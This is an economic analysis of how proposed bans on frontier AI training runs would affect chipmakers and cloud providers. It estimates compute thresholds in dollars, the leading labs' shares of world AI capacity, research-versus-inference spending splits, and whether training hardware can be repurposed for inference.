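# Exposure of chipmakers and cloud providers to a ban on frontier AI training runs

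## What would a ban on frontier training runs forbid, and who sells the computing power for them?

A ban on frontier AI training runs is a proposed law or treaty that would stop anyone from creating a new AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to prevent, or at least postpone, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It proposes a halt that could last for decades but would leave existing AI models in use. The halt would still cost some chipmakers and cloud providers money, because AI developers spend heavily on chips and rented data centres, and part of that spending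 goes on work that a ban would stop.

Developers use computing power to train AI models and to run them. A model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Engineers measure both jobs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes two. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by this rule training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). Inference with the finished model takes only about 74 billion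 FLOP per token, but the operator needs that much computation again for every token.

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only part of the computing power that goes into developing it. Researchers first test designs in smaller experiments. They also use older models to generate training data, and after the final run they use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length. The computing power used for all this is called research compute, and a law that forbids only very large final runs would leave most of it legal.

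Both training and inference run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the 16-bit precision developers have long used for training. Real training jobs reach perhaps 40% of that, about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, because the chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives.

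### Where a developer's dollar goes

Suppose a developer rents H100s from a cloud company for $2 an hour each, a round figure, though real prices vary with the contract. The rent has to cover electricity, the building, staff, interest and the chip itself. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. A chip rented continuously earns about $17,500 a year, so the cloud company needs about 21 months of rent to recover the purchase price alone. Over four years of continuous rental, about 45% of the rent would go towards the chip.

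That share mostly goes to Nvidia, which designs its chips but owns no chip factories. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Nvidia also needs high-bandwidth memory, another bottleneck, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

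A cloud provider pays for its chips upfront and collects rent on them over years. If the developer stops renting, the provider is left with hardware it has already paid for or borrowed to buy. Nvidia keeps the money from that sale but loses the next order. TSMC and ASML lose sales later, when Nvidia orders fewer chips and TSMC has less reason to expand.

Some companies have more than one role in the supply chain. Google trains its models in its own data centres on its own accelerators, TPUs, which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon rents out both Nvidia's chips and Trainium, an accelerator it designs itself. Meta buys accelerators mostly for its own use. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and specialist clouds such as CoreWeave do little besides renting out accelerators. A ban would reduce Google's and Meta's own spending on training as well as any revenue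 from outside customers, while CoreWeave would lose a customer and save little.

### What three proposals forbid and permit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes the loosest training limit of the three. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a model runs. Companies would have to report on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

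When Aguirre wrote, no known model had reached 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026 would use 2 × 10^27 FLOP or more, so a 10^27 limit would now forbid some frontier runs.

How a ban counts the computation used in training matters as much as the limit it sets. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total also includes the large model's training. Trial models that researchers discard on their own judgement do not count. A developer could therefore keep running many experiments, as long as no single model exceeded the limit.

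The highest risk tier in Aguirre's essay prohibits deploying, as well as training, any model that exceeds either cap. But the essay's example of a first step, a US pause order that would also bind foreign companies using US-made chips, covers only new training runs. It is therefore unclear whether a model that had already passed 10^27 FLOP could stay on the market. For a cloud provider that serves such a model, the answer could matter more than the training cap.

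The speed cap has a similar gap. A rate of 10^20 FLOP per second is the full output of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre approximates a model's rate by the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. Under that approximation, the cap would limit how many users a company could serve from one large site. But the formal definition counts only computations that could affect a given output, and separate users' conversations do not affect each other. Under that definition, the cap would hardly affect an ordinary chatbot and would restrict only very large systems working on one problem.

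Chipmakers would have to build controls into their products so that any cluster of fast-linked chips capable of 10^18 FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. Aguirre says in Keep the Future Human that AI hardware is a fairly small part of revenue for most of the companies involved, except Nvidia. This offers little reassurance, because Nvidia designs most of the chips. Aguirre expects demand to shift towards "Tool AI", which he says could deliver almost everything that people want from more general and autonomous systems.

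Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower, in a draft that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that the treaty body considers safe can get exemptions, even for training above the main limit.

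This draft also deals with data centres and chip sales in some detail:

- Owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must place it in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain in private hands, and they may run old models or do work unrelated to AI.
- If inspectors cannot verify what the chips in a facility are doing, the facility must shut down.
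- Chip factories may keep producing only under monitoring. Each sale or transfer of AI chips needs authorisation, and a transfer needs 14 days' notice.
- Research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and into better ways of making them, falls under the research restrictions.

The research restriction may be the most expensive item on the list for Nvidia and TSMC. Cloud companies replace working accelerators largely because better ones come out. If designers may not improve the chips, cloud companies lose much of their reason to replace them before they wear out, even if they only serve permitted models. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts interventions further up the supply chain as blunter, and a rule on chip sales fits that description because it binds companies that supply hospitals as much as those that supply frontier laboratories. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "would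 impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they don't estimate those costs. They mention compensation only for the case in which the US government seizes chips under eminent domain.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, relies more on licences and on forbidden capabilities. Its first stage, Phase 0, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for US policymakers, proposes thresholds for licensing. A developer would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud or data centre would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s, or about $3 million worth of chips). Licensed clouds would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, and fees from the regulated companies could fund the regulator.

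The outright prohibitions in the brief apply at any size. Developers could not build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, escapes its intended environment, or improves other AI systems. The last rule could significantly restrict the use of existing models, since developers already use them to write code for the next ones. A security board could also order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications already in use. But *A Narrow Path* would eventually move frontier development to a single international institution, so the suppliers would keep one large customer for training.

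### The thresholds in dollars

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second completes 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost rises in proportion to the FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares treaty proposals and finds regulatory thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, mostly below those in existing or former law.

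| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Rental cost | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 700 | $1,400 | Lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues list |
| 10^22 | 7,000 | $14,000 | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 | Ban on post-training of older models (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | Ban on training (Scher and colleagues) |
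| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | Training licence (ControlAI); extra duties under the EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | Reporting under a US executive order, since rescinded |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion | Ban on training (Keep the Future Human) |

These figures cover one run and exclude experiments, staff and data. They also depend on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations at half of peak speed, which makes an H100 about two and a half times as fast and lowers the cost of 10^24 FLOP to roughly $560,000. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives "around a million dollars", in the middle of that range. Newer chips lower the cost further.

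Finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s, worth $9 billion, which only a few companies can afford. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes 290 chips, which a start-up with modest funding, a bank or a national research programme could afford. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including openly released ones such as DeepSeek-V3. The limit on post-training would affect even smaller developers. A company that adapts an existing model to its own trade would break the law once it spent about $140,000 doing so, and 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

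MIRI defends the low limits, which can look excessive, by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system requires and that the requirement keeps falling. A cluster of 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest runs of 2025, which did not cause a catastrophe, but better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continues for two years before a treaty takes effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. Suppliers could not treat any threshold as fixed, because the same reasoning implies that regulators would lower the limits over time, and the draft lets the head of the treaty body change them immediately, for 30 days, in an emergency.

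The number of customers a cap affects is a poor guide to how much revenue suppliers would lose. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP bring in $140 million, as much as a single run of 10^26. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $700 million at the same rental price, and a cloud provider that lost it would need 500 customers training at MIRI's limit of 10^24 to replace the revenue. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 would therefore affect many more small buyers but comparatively little additional revenue. Suppliers' revenue depends more on whether the ban also covers the experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning that make up the rest of research compute.

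### Three versions of a ban

The proposals differ in too many details to estimate a loss for each clause, but three simplified cases cover most of the range.

A **narrow ban** forbids only final training runs above a high threshold. Aguirre's training cap comes closest, if considered without the rules on deployment and speed or the proposal for strict legal liability. Such liability could scare developers away from powerful autonomous systems well below the cap. Under a narrow ban, a laboratory would still rent computing power for experiments and for models just under the limit.

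A **broad ban** forbids all research compute aimed at more capable general models but lets companies keep running their existing models. The MIRI draft is slightly looser, since it lets developers train small general models with approved methods. It restricts research as well as large runs because better algorithms could otherwise make up for smaller runs.

A **broad ban with serving limits** also restricts running the most capable existing models. ControlAI's brief is the closest match because it includes licences for applications and shutdown powers, although it would license some of the large training runs that this ban forbids. Suppliers could also lose inference revenue, and with it the most obvious alternative use for idle chips.

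Delaying a ban could turn the second case into the third. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft believing that the models of 2025 were still safe enough to leave running. They argue that if, before a ban is in place, developers train a model that could do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments will have to control inference as well.

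## How much AI computing power goes into frontier training?

Nobody publishes the share of the world's AI chips that frontier developers use to make new models. An estimate has to multiply three numbers for which some evidence exists:

capacity removed = leading developers' share of world AI computing power × research share of their use × part of that research the ban forbids

A broad ban covers nearly all research compute, so the last number is close to 1. For a narrow ban, it is the share of research compute that goes into final training runs. Based on figures for the end of 2025, a broad ban would remove about 21 to 32% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a narrow ban would remove about 2 to 7%.

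### How much of the world's capacity the leading developers use

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, has made the most detailed estimates of who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares the world's total AI computing power with the amount used by five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now SpaceXAI, after SpaceX bought it).

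By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Some of these chips were not yet in use, because buyers have to assemble them into servers and install those in data centres. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months. If that was typical, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year. If the delay was six months, about 12 million were running.

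OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million AI chips, or 20 to 30% of all those in operation. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips, but they use many of them to choose which adverts and posts to show, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch AI guesses that Google and Meta each give about half of their chips to their own AI laboratories. That would add roughly 15% of world capacity, bringing the five developers' share to between 35 and 45%.

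Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, has a separate estimate for each laboratory at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
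| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones. The company disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into a number of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and can do as many 8-bit operations per second as 2.5 H100s. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s, which are equivalent to 1,210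 H100s. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling around that time. This gives an average of about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt across OpenAI's fleet. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other building systems, which would mean fewer chips.

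A company's computing power can also be estimated from its cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests that its annual rate of spending was about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024. Renting an H100 at $1.95 an hour costs about $17,000 a year, so Anthropic had around 209,000 H100-equivalents at that point. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from power capacity. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is decent evidence that the OpenAI estimate is about right.

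The other estimates are weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, although its cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which could explain the difference, but the memo could also be wrong.

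Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI starts with that split and guesses that DeepMind's research and models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. For Meta, it relies on analysts' remarks that the company divides its chips about equally between its laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and adverts.

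The five laboratories' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million. If only 12 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were running, or 60%, the laboratories' share would be about 48%. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives a higher figure, 51%, because the medians for Google and Meta assume that about 70% of those companies' chips were running. The range of 38 to 48% is close to Epoch AI's earlier range.

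The estimate could still be off by several percentage points. For example, if DeepMind were at the top of its range, the five would have almost a million more H100-equivalents, an increase equal to 6% of the world total of 16 million.

### How developers divide their computing between research and customers

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
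| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's research share fell from almost three-quarters to about half in a year. Epoch AI compiled the 2024 figures from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the period was three years, the 2024 research share would be 77%.

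OpenAI's compute bill rose to about $16 billion in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts the company's audited costs that year at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. This makes the $16 billion figure plausible. About half of the compute bill paid for research, which Epoch AI equates to 900,000 H100-equivalents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026, covering both research and inference, would be $50 billion. If the division stayed even, research would take $25 billion, but research's share fell between 2024 and 2025 and could quickly change again.

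Anthropic's figures for 2025 also come from press reports. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers, from which Epoch AI infers that it spent $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic later put its total 2025 spending on computing capacity at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is $0.5 billion more than training and inference together. If the whole difference was inference, training's share of the total would be 56% instead of 60%.

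Better data came from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving paying customers and at most 7% on free access to Claude. The remaining 66% or more paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about 52% a year earlier.

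Anthropic's research share rose even though its revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year. The cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled, so sales brought in money for research much faster than they used chips. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so the low share for inference is partly due to a shortage of computing.

The 66% is an imperfect measure of what a broad ban would stop, for two reasons. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost among activities. It also records its own use of Claude under research, but some of that use is ordinary inference with an existing model, such as an employee answering email or preparing a contract, which a broad ban would allow. The filing does not show how large this internal use is.

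Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish a comparable split. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 in a category that is mainly shared AI research. Epoch AI tentatively infers from this that DeepMind used around 1 million H100-equivalents for research, nearly two-thirds of its total. xAI probably spent less on inference than on research in 2024.

A reasonable range for the share of computing power used for research at all five laboratories is 55 to 67%. The lower figure is the combined share for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, when about 1.6 million of their 2.9 million H100-equivalents were used for research. The upper figure is close to Anthropic's minimum for early 2026 and to the rough figure for DeepMind.

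### Why published splits between training and inference disagree

Market forecasts often give inference a much larger share than these accounts do. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts inference at 58.6% of spending in 2025 and training at 41.4%, and forecasts that training will fall to 28.3% by 2030.

The Futurum Group, a market research firm, counts sales rather than all the computing that developers use. It estimates that the market was worth about $39 billion in 2025, including $16.3 billion for training. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12 billion on research compute that year, which would be three-quarters of that training market and leave very little for everyone else. The count also misses one of the largest users of training compute, because no sale takes place when DeepMind uses Google's own chips.

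Forecasters who agree on the facts can reach opposite results by choosing different totals. Research takes 55 to 67% of the five laboratories' capacity, but only 21 to 32% of the world's. A forecaster who divided by the world total could therefore defend a training share of just over 20%, while one who looked only at the laboratories would conclude that research takes more than half. The rest of the world's capacity isn't used only for inference. Its likely users, according to Epoch AI, include smaller language-model developers and work on video, biology, robotics and recommendation systems, all of which involve some training.

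Company accounts also differ in which computing they include. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and these may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding them to OpenAI's total could lower its 2025 research share from 50% to as little as 40%. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, so its inference figure already includes this use.

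The line between training and inference has also become less clear inside the laboratories. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the computing time. The same applies when a developer uses an existing model to write training data for a new one. A split by type of calculation would count much of this work as inference, while the developer's accountants would count it as research. A broad ban would stop this work because it is meant to produce a more capable model. Splits by purpose, like those in the developers' accounts, are therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a ban.

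The Futurum Group expects annual spending on training in the market it covers to grow from $16.3 billion in 2025 to $42.2 billion in 2030, even as training's share of the total falls. Suppliers therefore wouldn't necessarily have less to lose from a ban as that share shrinks.

### How much of research compute goes into final runs

A narrow ban would forbid a much smaller part of this work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) find that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to other research compute, including models that the companies never released.

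The companies disclosed total research spending but not the cost of individual runs, so Denain and Wu calculate that cost from the amount of computation in each released model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main part of training and much less for reinforcement learning. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, for example, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values to find the range of plausible results. They also compare each period's spending with models released about three months later, since a company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it.

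MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo, final runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, close to the figure for Z.ai. That 12% is somewhat too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves the experiments behind them in the total. MiniMax may also have needed fewer experiments because it could learn from others. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. A company at the frontier has less to copy and must test more ideas itself, which is a reason to expect the largest developers to resemble OpenAI more than MiniMax. However, OpenAI's figure covers only 2024, and reinforcement learning may have changed the proportions since then.

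All three percentages refer to spending. Final runs would account for a larger share of FLOP, because chips often sit idle during experiments while engineers fix faults or prepare the next job. Spending is the better measure of suppliers' exposure, since a cloud company charges by the hour for a rented chip whether or not the customer is using it.

The loss from a narrow ban also depends on its compute threshold. OpenAI's largest run of the period was GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges give about 200 million chip-hours, or $400 million at $2 an hour, out of roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. At the sustained speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, that is nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have removed most of the spending by stopping this run, while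 allowing almost all the others. A cap of 10^24 would have stopped nearly every run, including the one for the small GPT-4o mini, which took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^27 would have stopped no known run in 2024 or 2025, so its immediate cost to suppliers would have been zero.

### What each ban would remove

The ranges combine as follows. The low column multiplies all the low values and the high column all the high ones.

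| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories' share of working AI capacity | 38% | 48% |
| Research share of their use | 55% | 67% |
| **Removed by a broad ban** | **21%** | **32%** |
| Final runs' share of research compute | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| **Removed by a narrow ban** | **2%** | **7%** |

The broad ban would free between 3.4 and 3.8 million H100-equivalents. This range is proportionally narrower than the 21 to 32% range because much of the uncertainty in the percentages is about how many of the world's other chips were running. Using OpenAI's lowest and highest research shares, 50% and 74%, would widen the percentage range only slightly, to between 19 and 35%.

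The broad-ban range is more likely to be too high than too low in one respect, because it treats everything the five laboratories spend on research as work towards more capable general models. Some of it goes into video and image models, which a regulator might regard as narrow systems and allow. OpenAI's Sora Turbo, a video model, may have used as much as 10^26 FLOP. Some of Anthropic's internal use of Claude would also continue. If a fifth of research compute fell outside the ban, the range would drop to about 17 to 26%.

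For the narrow ban, 2 to 3% is more plausible than 7%, because the top of the range applies MiniMax's proportions to companies that spend many times as much. But 2 to 3% could understate the damage. Developers run many of their experiments to prepare for a larger model, and if the law forbids that model, they may see less reason to run them. They might instead use the same chips to make the best possible model just below the cap, in which case research compute would hardly fall. Developers would probably do this under a temporary or modest cap. A permanent cap could gradually move the loss towards that of a broad ban, as developers ran out of useful things to test within the limit.

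Final training runs also use capacity unevenly, which the annual average doesn't show. Epoch AI links the training of GPT-4.5 to a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. A ban that removed 2% of the industry's annual demand could leave a site like this without its main workload for months.

### Smaller developers under a low cap

A threshold as low as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would also affect companies other than the five laboratories. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, those sums would rent about 8,000 and 12,000 H100s for a full year.

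Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, but that count does not show how many companies made them. If there were 20 to 50 smaller developers about the size of MiniMax and Z.ai, together they would use 160,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for research, or 1 to 5% of world capacity. A broad ban at that threshold would then remove roughly 22 to 37% in total. Banning only their final training runs would add at most about one percentage point to the narrow-ban figure.

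The estimate assumes a number of developers and leaves out some potentially large users. Epoch AI has no good figures for the computing that Amazon and Microsoft use to develop their own models, and it thinks both may have a great deal. Smaller developers devote a larger share of their computing to research, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, so a supplier that rented chips to such companies would lose most of their business under a broad ban.

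### How the shares have changed since the end of 2025

The amount at stake has grown since these measurements. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The report doesn't separate research from inference. If research still took two-thirds of this spending, it would have cost Anthropic about $6.6 billion in three months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

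The share of world capacity has probably risen as well. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold each year, and Anthropic's has probably grown faster, while the world's has roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of world capacity kept outgrowing the rest of the world at this pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It doubts that this can last that long, because chip production would eventually limit their growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined share of 15–20% at the end of 2025. One year at these rates would raise it to about 20–27%. If the other three laboratories kept their shares and the division between research and inference stayed the same, a broad ban at the end of 2026 would remove 24–37% of world capacity.

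Part of this growth is only chips moving between the five. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had used. Adding them to Anthropic's total without subtracting them from SpaceXAI's would count them twice, so the true increase may be somewhat smaller.

Prices also vary too much to convert a percentage of capacity directly into a percentage of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's computing costs Google less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because Google uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 newer chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Suppliers would therefore lose much less from an hour of research cut at DeepMind than from the loss of an hour rented at that price.

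## Can chips and data centres built for training be used for inference?

Almost all the accelerators that a broad ban would free up can run finished models. Data centres commonly use Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs for both training and inference, and as of January 2026 nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). But the long-range network that joins the chips for training would lose most of its value, and older chips perform worse at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests.

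| | Frontier training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | The main limit | The main limit when reading a prompt, but not when writing an answer |
| Memory | Holds the model and extra numbers for adjusting it | Holds the model and data on every open conversation; its speed limits how fast answers appear |
| Links between chips | Tens of thousands of chips or more exchange large messages | Eight to a few hundred chips exchange small, frequent messages |
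| Distance to users | Irrelevant | Adds a slight delay; some customers need a local site |
| Load | Constant for weeks | Rises and falls with users' working day |

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Each parameter the chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy, much as they do in training. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch parameters again for every token and does very little arithmetic with each. In the Qwen3 model, decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

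Yuan and Long (2026) calculate how much arithmetic capacity this leaves unused in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. The paper promotes a rival chip, but this calculation relies on published specifications. An H100 can do 591 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Writing an answer for one user takes about four operations per byte if the parameters are stored in 4 bits, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. When the chip serves several users together, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so about 148 simultaneous users would keep it fully occupied.

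Many recent models need far more users than that. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses only 8 of them for any one token. Each expert therefore handles only one token in 32, and the number of users needed rises to about 4,700. A server with eight H100s has enough memory for only about 2,200 long conversations, so operators spread the model over more chips. DeepSeek uses 144 for each copy. Yuan and Long estimate that a million tokens cost $21 on a single eight-chip server at a comfortable reading speed and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips.

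A former training site has more than enough chips for such clusters. The low price also depends on thousands of people using the same model at once, which a large developer can arrange more easily than a company that rents one server for its own staff.

### What keeps its value at a training site

The accelerators, their memory, the power supply and the cooling remain useful for inference. Decode, the stage of inference that generates output tokens, often needs less electricity than training because the arithmetic units do less work. Yuan and Long assume that a lightly used eight-chip H100 server draws 5 kilowatts, while Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per chip would imply 11.6 kilowatts for eight chips.

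Short links inside a rack can even become more valuable for inference. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips through one very fast network, whereas its standard B200 servers connect only eight this way. In a test of DeepSeek-R1 by the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as the smaller servers.

A cluster converted from training to inference makes much less use of the network between its racks and buildings. The 290,000 H100s needed to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days have to exchange updates throughout. For inference, the owner could divide the same chips into about 2,000 groups of 144, each running its own copy of a model and exchanging little data with the others. Even if the long-range network made up 15% of the cluster's purchase price, the owner would lose that money but could still serve as many users.

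Remote data centres can serve users with little extra delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip to a user 3,000 kilometres away adds 30 milliseconds before an answer begins. That is about the time it takes to generate one token: *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a typical provider of DeepSeek-R1 served each user about 35 tokens per second, or one every 29 milliseconds. Legal borders can matter more than distance. Anthropic says that its customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need data centres in their own region, so a site in Tennessee could not serve all of them.

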